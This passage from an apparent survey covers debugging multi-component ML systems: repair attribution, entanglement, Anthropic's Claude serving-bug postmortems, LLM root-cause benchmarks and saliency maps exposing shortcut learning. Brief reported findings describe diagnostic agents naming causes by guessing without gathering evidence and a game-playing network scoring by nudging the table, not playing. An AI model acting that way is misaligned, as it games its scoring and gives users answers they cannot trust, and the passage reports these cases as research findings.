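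The result also depends on what counts as a repair. Suppose people repair the captioner by writing the correct caption, whatever the tags were. That repair alone now brings the system to 100%, and perfecting the detector afterwards adds nothing. The captioner's share becomes 18, the average of 26 and 10, and the detector's becomes 8, the average of 16 and 0. The ranking has reversed although the system is the same. Replacing the last component's output with the right answer hides every earlier mistake, so it is fairer to replace it with the best output possible for the input that the component received. This is why the workers who repaired the language model did not see the image.

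Computing the shares requires a run for every combination of repairs, or eight runs for three components. Nushi and colleagues report five (no repair, each component alone, and all three), which aren't enough to calculate a Shapley split of the 29.1 points. All four combinations are available for the two detector repairs. Correcting objects gets a share of 11.1 points and correcting activities gets −0.9.

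### Entangled components

Repairing a component can do harm when another has been adjusted to compensate for its fault. Suppose the hospital's sepsis score runs 10 points low. The staff wanted alerts at a score of 35, noticed that they were missing patients, and lowered the threshold to 25, which gave them exactly the alerts they wanted. If the vendor then corrects the score, a healthy patient who used to score 18 will score 28 and trigger a false alarm.

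Suppose 60 healthy patients have correct scores from 25 to 34, and 8 septic patients have correct scores from 35 to 44. Correcting only the score adds 60 false alarms. Raising only the threshold, to 35, means that the 8 septic patients get no alert. Making both repairs leaves every alert decision unchanged. If each wrong decision counts equally, the Shapley share is −26 for the score repair and +26 for the threshold repair. Anyone who relied on these shares and raised only the threshold would miss the 8 septic patients.

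*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes the same situation. A model that uses a badly calibrated signal has probably adjusted to the error, so it performs worse if the signal's owners correct the calibration without notice. Sculley and colleagues call the general condition *entanglement* and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a learned model changes, retraining may change the weight of every other input, so nobody can improve one part in isolation.

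Teams can also stack corrections on top of one another. A team with a model for one problem may need an answer to a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Another team then adds a correction to that correction. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate makes the system worse. They recommend building the correction into the original model or accepting the extra work of a separate model. For signals that change without notice, they suggest freezing a copy and switching to the new version only after testing it, although the copy may become outdated.

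The hospital may need to fix the two faults even though they cancel out, because other programs may read the same score. If a bed-planning program also uses it, the lowered threshold does not correct that program's input. Sculley and colleagues call such programs "undeclared consumers" when the model's owners don't know about them. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of updates to cloud image-recognition services, which can cause errors in the programs that call them.

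Components can become entangled even when neither feeds the other. Suppose three models vote on the labels of ten images. Model A is wrong on images 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4 and 5, and model C on 6. No two models are wrong on the same image, so the majority is always right. An update then corrects A on its three images but makes it wrong on 4 and 5. A's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 80% because A and B now make the same mistakes.

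Several small changes can interact in a similar way. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that was given seven changes in one batch, each safe by itself. Together they reversed which of its two kinds of mistake was more common, so that it correctly identified 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of changes did not restore the original balance.

### Improvements that stay harmful after retraining

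In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that makes one model better at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new outputs. The hospital example does not meet this definition, because the hospital can undo the damage from the corrected score by resetting the threshold.

To explain how this can happen, they break down the later model's error. Let E₀ be the lowest error that any system could reach on the task. Let E₁ be the lowest error that any later model could reach using the earlier model's outputs, E₂ the lowest that a later model of the chosen type could reach, and E₃ the error of the model that the team actually trained. Then

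E₃ − E₀ = (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

A self-defeating improvement has to increase at least one of the three differences.

- **Upstream error, E₁ − E₀,** grows when the earlier model improves at something the later one does not need. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which ruins a later model that identifies breeds.
- **Downstream approximation error, E₂ − E₁,** grows when the new outputs are more accurate but need a more complex rule. If the later model can only separate two classes with a straight line, it may do worse on accurate points that need a curve.
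- **Downstream estimation error, E₃ − E₂,** grows when the later model could use the better outputs but has too few training examples to learn how.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system that a self-driving car might use. A first model takes a pair of images from side-by-side cameras and estimates the *disparity* of each point, which is how far it shifts between the images. Nearer objects shift more, so disparity gives distance. Separate models then use the resulting 3D map to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one version of the disparity model to minimize errors in distance and another to minimize errors in disparity. The version trained on disparity did better on the chosen test, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. They trained car and pedestrian detectors for each version.

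Car detection got slightly worse with the better disparity model. Average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with the Point-RCNN detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with Frustum PointNet. Wu and colleagues think upstream error was responsible, because the new disparity model was better within 20 metres but worse beyond, and most cars are farther away than that. Both drops are about one point and compare single reported values, so chance may account for some of the decline.

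Pedestrian detection showed a larger effect with Point-RCNN, whose score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. This was surprising because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. The researchers suspected that noisy data on distant pedestrians was harming the detector's training. When they left those pedestrians out, the new disparity model scored higher than the old one, 34.20 against 30.53. This supports their diagnosis, since changing the suspected cause removed the effect. But 34.20 is no better than the original system's 34.42. Frustum PointNet did improve on the original system, from 43.02 to 46.14.

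A counterfactual repair of the disparity model would not have revealed this. With perfect disparities, Point-RCNN scored 68.06 on cars and 55.19 on pedestrians. A perfect repair shows how much a component limits the system, but a realistic, partial improvement can still make the system worse. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect repairs, by putting only some of the workers' corrections into the system.

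### Are these just feature interactions?

Kästner and colleagues use the captioning study to argue that software engineers have met this problem before. A *feature interaction* is unexpected behaviour that appears when someone combines features that work separately. The classic case is a telephone line with both call forwarding and call waiting, which handle a call to a busy line in conflicting ways. Another example is a pair of plugins for the blogging software WordPress, one of which replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast while the other replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it damages the weather tag, even though each plugin does what its developer intended.

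On this view, the teddy-bear caption is also a feature interaction. The language model copes with wrong words by inventing likelier scenes, which usually helps but does harm when an unlikely word is correct. Engineers have long built reliable systems from parts whose specifications are weak or partly wrong, and Kästner and colleagues think that some of their methods carry over:

- **Test the whole system.** Developers of the captioning system could check that captions stay short whatever the detector lists.
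- **Isolate the parts.** Android apps mostly cannot read each other's files, and they communicate through channels that the operating system controls.
- **Settle conflicts by a rule chosen in advance.** If a car's cruise control, map and emergency braking suggest different speeds, the car can take the lowest.

The captioning system's reranker already works somewhat like such a rule, but it learned from data how to combine the other components' outputs. For instance, it might learn to give low ranks to captions that mention people.

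The comparison is useful because an engineer who expects interactions will examine the connection between two components instead of arguing over which one is defective. The hospital's threshold fits the comparison well. The staff can specify that an alert should go out at a correct score of 35, and by that rule both the score and the threshold are wrong. Correcting one exposes the error in the other, as often happens in ordinary software.

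But the comparison has limits, some of which Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. They note that correcting one component's output in a tax program should never make the system less correct, apart from exposing bugs that were already there. They can't say the same of a captioner, because nobody can write down all its correct outputs. The WordPress developer can also read the two replacement rules, predict the clash and fix it by changing the order. A language model's habit of inventing people comes from many learned weights, and retraining may remove that habit or create a new one. Wu and colleagues' estimation error has no obvious counterpart in the plugins, because they don't learn from data and so can't fail from having seen too little of it. The older methods can therefore help contain interactions between learned components, but they are less useful for predicting them.

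### Assigning shares without correct answers

Counterfactual repair needs someone to supply correct outputs. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids this requirement by using *metamorphic testing*, which checks how a component's output changes when its input changes. For example, a tester who does not know what an image shows can still check whether a classifier gives it the same label after a little noise is added.

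The main test system for SETA (State-based Execution Trace Analysis) is a set of models for inspecting railways. A detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and for some types of object it calls one of five classifiers, for example to read the speed limit. SETA runs the system on an original image and on an altered copy, recording which components run and what each one outputs. It then checks each component against a set of rules. On the altered image, the detector may miss objects but may not report new ones. Each remaining object must keep its label, and the overlap between its old and new boxes must exceed 0.9. A classifier must give the same label as before.

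A component passes a run only if it obeys all its rules, and the system passes only if every component does. SETA calculates a failure contribution, FC, and a share, α, for each component i:

FCᵢ = (failed runs in which component i breaks a rule) / (all failed runs)

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (the sum of FC over all components)

Suppose 40 of 100 altered images lead to a failed run. The detector breaks a rule in 30 of those 40 runs and the speed-sign classifier in 20, including 10 in which both do. The detector's FC is 30/40 = 0.75 and the classifier's is 20/40 = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

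Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the railway system on images with simulated fog, snow, blur and other disturbances. Only two of the five classifiers ran. The detector had the highest value under all ten disturbances for which they list results. For fog, the values were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The values cannot be shares as the formula defines them, because they add up to 0.85 for fog and 1.05 for brightness instead of 1. They may be closer to failure rates. The detector can also violate more rules than a classifier, which alone could give it a higher value.

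The researchers also compared SETA's accuracy estimates for three image classifiers that work independently with the classifiers' actual accuracy. The estimates were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points too high. SETA ranked a custom-built network as the worst, with an estimated accuracy of 81.33%. Its actual accuracy was 80.00%, and VGG16 was the worst at 79.84%, but the two are so close that the wrong order matters little. In a third test, on text recognition with seven images, an average of 60.7% of the altered copies gave nearly the same text as the original. In none of these tests did the researchers plant a known fault in one component to see whether SETA would give that component the largest share.

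### When an association shows a cause

Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their shares as "correlational, not causal". One reason is that any broken rule counts as a system failure, so a component that breaks a rule is always associated with failure, even if the final output is fine. For example, if fog shifts the box around a signpost that no classifier needs to read, and the overlap drops to 0.85, SETA still records a failure.

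The algorithm can also attribute a failure to the wrong component. In a failed run, it adds a count to any component that ran on only one of the two images. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, it hasn't broken a rule, because it is allowed to miss objects. The speed-sign classifier gets the extra count, even though the missed sign never reached it.

SETA can show that a disturbance such as fog changed the system's behaviour, because the altered image differs from its original only in that disturbance and the runs are deterministic. This intervention on the input does not show that the detector's error caused the classifier's, because the fog reaches both components.

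Chowdhury and D'Souza argue that the shares can approximate causal influence if the rules for each component are strong and comprehensive enough. Complete rules would help an engineer who goes through a trace in order, looking for a component that received a correct input but produced a wrong output. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a similar approach for language-model agents. But SETA's shares count every broken rule, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The current rules are also incomplete, since a box can keep an overlap of 0.92 and still cut off part of a number.

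An engineer can test which component caused the error by swapping outputs between the two runs, which SETA has already recorded. Suppose the classifier labels a sign as 80 in the clear image and 60 in the foggy one. The engineer crops the sign from the foggy image using the box from the clear image. If the classifier now outputs 80, the shifted box was necessary for the error. If it still outputs 60, the fog on the sign was enough to cause the error. She can then use the foggy run's box on the clear image to see whether the shifted box is enough by itself. This is counterfactual repair, with the clear run instead of human workers supplying the correct outputs, so it works only if the clear run was right.

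Engineers could also take a statistical approach, disturbing the output of one randomly chosen component at a time and leaving everything else alone. If disturbing a component often spoils the final output, the system is sensitive to that component. This test would not show which components contain faults.

Newer methods apply such experiments to language-model agents. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, repeats the steps after it and checks whether the agent now succeeds. *CARE* (2026) replays the failures of customer-service agents, varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and labels unresolved cases "multi-cause or unknown". But a repair experiment can only identify causes it can change. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that alter the steps of financial agents but leave out infrastructure faults. If an agent loses money because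 a payment record arrived late, those methods may attribute the loss to one of the agent's decisions or find no cause.

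## Faults in data, code and serving

In August 2025, some users of the language model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributes the decline entirely to bugs in the software that serves the model, rather than to a change in the model itself.

That software chooses a server for each request. The model on that server assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and other code then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and offers it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Two people who type the same question can therefore reach the same model through different services or on different chips.

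### Three bugs in August 2025

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's service, the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

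The second bug was a wrong setting that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change.

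The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). The code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Engineers confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. They undid it for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. They could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution.

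A model explanation would have helped little here. A feature attribution can score how much each word of an English question contributed to a stray Thai word in the answer, but the fault was not in the question. The engineers needed to know why a request failed on one route when the same request would have succeeded on another.

### A workaround that hid a deeper bug

The compiler bug dates back to at least December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the *temperature* was zero, a setting at which the model should always output that token. They added a workaround.

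In August 2025 the engineers traced the problem to rounding. The model calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. In the 16-bit format, 0.4012 and 0.4009 round to the same number, so a 16-bit operation may treat two tokens as tied while a 32-bit operation ranks the first one higher. When operations disagreed about which token was most probable, the most probable token could be lost. The engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

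Removing the workaround exposed a second fault that it had also been hiding. The code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The engineers had explained the rounding problem correctly, but acting on their explanation still made some answers worse. Similarly, correcting the hospital's sepsis score while the lowered threshold was in place would have caused false alarms.

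The bug was hard to isolate because its behaviour changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Since the rest of the program was the same, the comparison pointed to the TPU version of the method. They replaced it with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

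### Why diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of a test's 1,000 questions right, but only 70% on the wrong type of server. If the test questions take the same routes as users' requests and 0.8% go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by 0.08 percentage points. If 16% do, it falls by 1.6 points, which is still hard to tell from chance because the standard error is about 1.3 points. An engineer who already suspects the servers can send all 1,000 questions to the wrong type, and she will see a drop of about 10 points.

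Users' reports did not show that the servers were at fault. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together the bugs looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find and reproduce examples.

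Anthropic expanded its public account of the faults over several days. On 9 September, its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs and described both as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem of 17 September described three bugs and gave 16 September, rather than the log's 4 September, as the date the routing repair was completed on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

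### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
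| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

In 2025 the faults were in the infrastructure that runs the model. This time they were in the product built on top of it, and the infrastructure was unaffected. Only the repeated deletion was a bug in the ordinary sense. The other two changes did what their developers intended, so a search for defective code would have missed them. After users said they preferred better answers to faster ones, Anthropic called the lower effort setting "the wrong tradeoff".

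The deletion bug removed the reasoning behind Claude's earlier edits, and sometimes the reasoning behind its current task. If a user asked why Claude had repeated an edit, Claude no longer had its original reasoning to consult. The bug probably also caused a seemingly unrelated complaint that usage limits were running out too fast, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

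They identified the length instruction by *ablation*, removing lines from Claude's standing instructions and measuring the effect of each. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm, but on one evaluation in a broader set, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Ablation is an intervention in the sense of the previous sections, because only the line changes.

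InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) focuses on how the three changes produced such varied symptoms. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed information during the incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. LeadDev's charge that Anthropic degraded the tool "silently" is too strong for the effort setting, which Anthropic says it announced inside the product. The charge fits the deletion bug better, although Anthropic did not know about that bug at first.

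### Tracing a mistake to training data

In the earlier example of five mislabelled cars, correcting any single label changed nothing. Chakarov and colleagues therefore give each training record i a probability of sufficiency:

PS(Yᵢ) = Pr( X[Yᵢ ← yᵢ] = x | X ≠ x, Yᵢ ≠ yᵢ )

Here X = x is the model's mistake and yᵢ is record i's label in the original training set. The score covers all alternative labellings of the training set in which record i has the other label and the mistake does not occur. It is the probability that changing record i's label back to yᵢ brings the mistake back.

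Suppose the model calls a new car an animal whenever at least three of the five training cars are labelled "animal", and that every labelling of the five is equally likely. The first car is labelled "vehicle" and the model is right in 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 labellings, those in which at most two of the other four cars are labelled "animal". Changing the first car's label to "animal" causes the mistake in the 6 of these where exactly two of the others are labelled "animal", so the first car's label scores 6/11, or about 0.55. The label of a dog that has no influence on the result scores 0.

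Retraining a model for every labelling would take too long. Chakarov and colleagues' tool, Psi, trains the model once, records some intermediate values and uses them to approximate the effect of other labels. It also concentrates on labellings close to the recorded one, on the assumption that few labels are wrong.

To test Psi, the researchers mislabelled 10% of the records in four datasets. In two datasets the errors followed a pattern, such as labelling film reviews negative if they contained a particular word. Between 58% and 100% of the records that Psi flagged were mislabelled, compared with 10% of records picked at random. The bad labels raised one film-review model's error rate on new reviews from 18% to 26%. Reversing every label that Psi flagged lowered it to 21%.

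Random mistakes were harder to find. On one artificial dataset, a logistic regression had an error rate of 47% even with clean labels, and only 11% of the flagged records were mislabelled. The added errors had hardly changed the model's outputs, and Psi depends on such changes.

Psi handled only two kinds of classifier, on datasets of 1,000 to 4,000 records, and its designers left neural networks to future work. It also assumed that the training code was correct.

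### Searching recorded runs

When the cause might be the data, the code or a setting, an engineer can look for what the failed runs have in common. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) presents MLDebugger, a tool that automates this search. It starts with a record of earlier runs, looks for a combination of settings that appears only in failures, and tests it with new runs. In the paper's example, a run fails if its score is below 0.6.

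| Run | Dataset | Learning method | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris | Logistic regression | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Digits | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 7 | Iris | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.1 |

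After the first three runs, the tool identifies gradient boosting as a possible cause. It tests that method twice more, and run 5 succeeds, so gradient boosting alone can't be the cause. The next candidate is version 2.0 of the software library. Runs 6 and 7 use it with other methods and both fail, so the tool reports version 2.0 as the root cause. However, Lourenço and colleagues count settings as a root cause only if every run with them fails, and two of the six combinations with version 2.0 are still untested. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows.

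The researchers tested MLDebugger on data from three public competitions, about life insurance, breast cancer and restaurant revenue. They first ran every combination of settings to establish the true causes of failure. When MLDebugger could keep running until it found a cause, it found a correct one every time and named no false ones. It made mistakes when limited to a few runs. The researchers also tested two older methods that analyse runs but do not propose new ones. One also blamed settings that did not always lead to failure, and the other missed causes such as "any method except this one".

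Some of these causes are not faults. The tool identified two learning methods as causes when the researchers required an accuracy of 0.4 on the insurance data, and every method except random forest when they raised the requirement.

Intermittent failures are a more serious problem. One successful run is enough to rule out a suspected cause only if the fault appears every time. Anthropic's compiler bug could spoil the answer to a prompt on one request and not on the next, so an engineer would have to repeat each combination many times and compare failure rates.

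*DataTrace* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can trace a data fault back through a graph of the records and steps that produced a result. It scores the evidence an agent inspected as well as its answer, because an agent can name the right cause by guessing.

### Language models that diagnose incidents

Most research on automatic diagnosis in running systems is about ordinary online services, which are made up of many small programs that call one another. Engineers investigate failures in these services using *telemetry*, which means the logs, measurements and request traces that the programs produce. Companies serve AI models through such systems, so the results are also relevant to failures like Anthropic's misrouted requests.

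Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026) introduced a test with 59 incidents. For each one, an agent searches the files and submits a list of causes. It scores 0 if it misses a true cause; otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. In one incident, a network rule blocks users from reaching a shop's front end. Naming the rule alone earns 1, naming the rule and the front end earns 0.5, and naming only the front end earns 0.

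Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch with an average of 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol has since taken first place on the continuing leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. In the May results, longer investigations did not produce better answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%.

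Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that agents that investigate too much add false causes, such as the program the testers used to inject the fault. Under Halpern's definition, that program would usually be an actual cause too. The benchmark counts only causes at the level its designers chose, so the score partly measures whether an agent chooses the same level.

Other benchmarks check the investigation as well as the answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gave eleven models 754 cases from two test services. The best accuracy was 0.78 on one service and 0.68 on the other. But GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on the first service and 29.4% on the second. An engineer given such an answer could not tell it from a good guess. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls a related problem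 "keyword luck" and adds labels for the path along which each fault spread.

Older methods often do badly on the same material. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that a method for learning a causal graph from telemetry missed the cause completely in 71 of 89 cases, because it had only tens of measurements to learn from. A hand-built agent system first narrowed the search to at most 15 candidates, but these included the true cause in only 57.8% of cases. Language models with simple tools and more freedom did better.

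High scores on a benchmark may not carry over to another system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems, and warn engineers against assuming that the overall winner is the best choice for their own system. The information available also varies. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures, gives neither the time a fault began nor a period known to be free of faults, which rules out most existing methods. Anthropic's engineers faced a similar difficulty in August 2025, when they opened an investigation weeks after the first bug became active.

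### Showing evidence and doubt

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated failures and identified 16 common reasoning errors, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right. An engineer who can inspect the reasoning may therefore be able to catch a bad diagnosis before acting on it.

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, propose a system that keeps the reasoning in a form that people can check. Agents collect *evidence*, each piece tied to its place in the telemetry, and derive *findings* from it. The system breaks each *hypothesis* about the cause into *claims* to verify. Expert agents then give *assessments*, which say that the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system ranks hypotheses by

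Score(h) = Σ [ Sup(c, h) − Con(c, h) ]

where the sum runs over the claims c of hypothesis h, and Sup and Con are the support and contradiction for each. If every verdict counts as 1, a hypothesis with three supported claims and one contradicted claim scores 2. So does a hypothesis with two supported claims and no contradictions, which is one reason to show people the verdicts as well as the ranking. Bi and colleagues do not treat the score as a probability.

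An investigation can end as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. In one incident, a surge of connections came with heavy system load and storage problems. A version of the system without the explicit record reported the case as solved and gave a saturated disk as the cause. JustDiag rated it more likely that the connections had overwhelmed an application, but marked the case as stalled. It also listed two alternatives, the evidence against each explanation, and a further check that could help distinguish between them.

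Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. GPT-5.4 graded each diagnosis against an account written by the centre's engineers. JustDiag scored 57.7 for its answers and 50.5 for its process, compared with 51.0 and 44.0 for the version without the record. It reached a conclusion in 62 cases, while the other version did so in 65. JustDiag took 45% longer and used 42% more tokens, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

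In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the links to evidence lowered the process score from 53.8 to 35.4 but the answer score only from 53.6 to 49.1, which shows that an answer can read almost as well without support. Removing the competition between hypotheses raised the answer score slightly, to 55.8, but ten cases are too few to show that competition does harm. Only three cases stalled in the full test, too few to show whether JustDiag stalls at the right times.

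Ranking rival hypotheses is less suited to incidents with several simultaneous causes. In late August 2025, three bugs were degrading Claude's answers at the same time, so three explanations were correct, each for some of the requests. Bi and colleagues also acknowledge that their system may miss business or deployment causes that telemetry doesn't show. Claude Code's lower default effort could easily have been one of these, since every server might have appeared healthy while users received worse answers.

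## Testing whether feature attributions expose faults

Feature attributions could not have found Anthropic's serving bugs, but they are more likely to expose a fault when the model itself has learned a spurious correlation. Test accuracy may not reveal such a fault because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the test data often contains the same misleading pattern as the training data.

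### Two ways to score an input

Suppose a model scores photographs from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to show a horse:

score = min(1, 0.3h + 0.8t)

Here h is how clearly a horse is visible, and t is how clearly a photographer's tag is visible in the corner, both from 0 to 1. The model uses the tag because many horse pictures in the training data had one. In one photograph both are fully visible, so the sum is 1.1 and the model gives the maximum score of 1.

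A *gradient method* measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. For this photograph the plain gradient is 0 for both inputs, because a slightly fainter tag would still leave the sum above 1. A method called *integrated gradients* gets around this. It starts from a blank image x̄ and adds up the gradients of the score F on the way to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

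As α goes from 0 to 1, the horse and the tag appear. The score rises to 1 when α is about 0.91 and then stays there. The horse therefore gets 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.27 and the tag gets 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.73.

LIME is a *perturbation method*, meaning it hides parts of the input. It then fits a linear formula to the model's resulting scores. The model scores the full photograph 1, the horse alone 0.3, the tag alone 0.8 and neither 0. The best-fitting formula has a weight of 0.25 for the horse and 0.75 for the tag. These weights are also the Shapley values of the two inputs, which SHAP, another common method, approximates. LIME normally counts versions closer to the original more heavily, but this example counts them all equally.

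Both methods show that the tag matters more than the horse. But if the photograph has no tag, integrated gradients gives the tag an attribution of 0, and LIME has no tag to hide. An engineer using either method on such a photograph would not learn that pasting a tag onto a picture of an empty field raises the picture's score from 0 to 0.8.

For a real image, these methods score pixels or patches, and software displays the scores as a heat map, also called a *saliency map*.

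### Horses and source tags

The example above simplifies a real case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two accurate classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. The researchers made heat maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes a model's output score backwards through its layers, dividing it at each step, until every pixel has a share.

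For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, but the neural network's barely changed. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's label from "car" to "horse".

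According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed the tags until then, so a heat map can expose an unsuspected fault. But conditions were favourable, because the pictures contained the tag and the researchers had a second model whose maps made the first model's look odd by comparison.

The neural network had a fault of its own, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heat maps for all 20 types of object. They found it only after software grouped the maps by similarity. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the images. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

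The researchers also made heat maps for a network that played a pinball video game. After the network had trained for a long time, the maps no longer highlighted the flippers. It had learned to score without them by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch. Whether this is a fault depends on what the network is for, because the strategy gets excellent scores in the video game, but a real pinball table would register a tilt after a few hard nudges.

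### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of the teams took their positive cases from one source and their negative cases from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated whether such models recognize the disease or just the source. They were suspicious before they started, according to an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked.

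They trained models in the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from one US hospital. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. The team then ruled out some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the team counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

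DeGrave and colleagues then produced heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These letters differed in style between the two sources. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the model's output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

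The heat maps therefore helped find the cause of a fault that the team already suspected and the Spanish X-rays had exposed. DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at other hospitals isn't enough, because some shortcuts also work there. For example, patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both the US and the Spanish data. A model that uses position may pass a test at another hospital, so someone has to check what it relies on. The team concludes that hospitals should require explanation methods before using such models.

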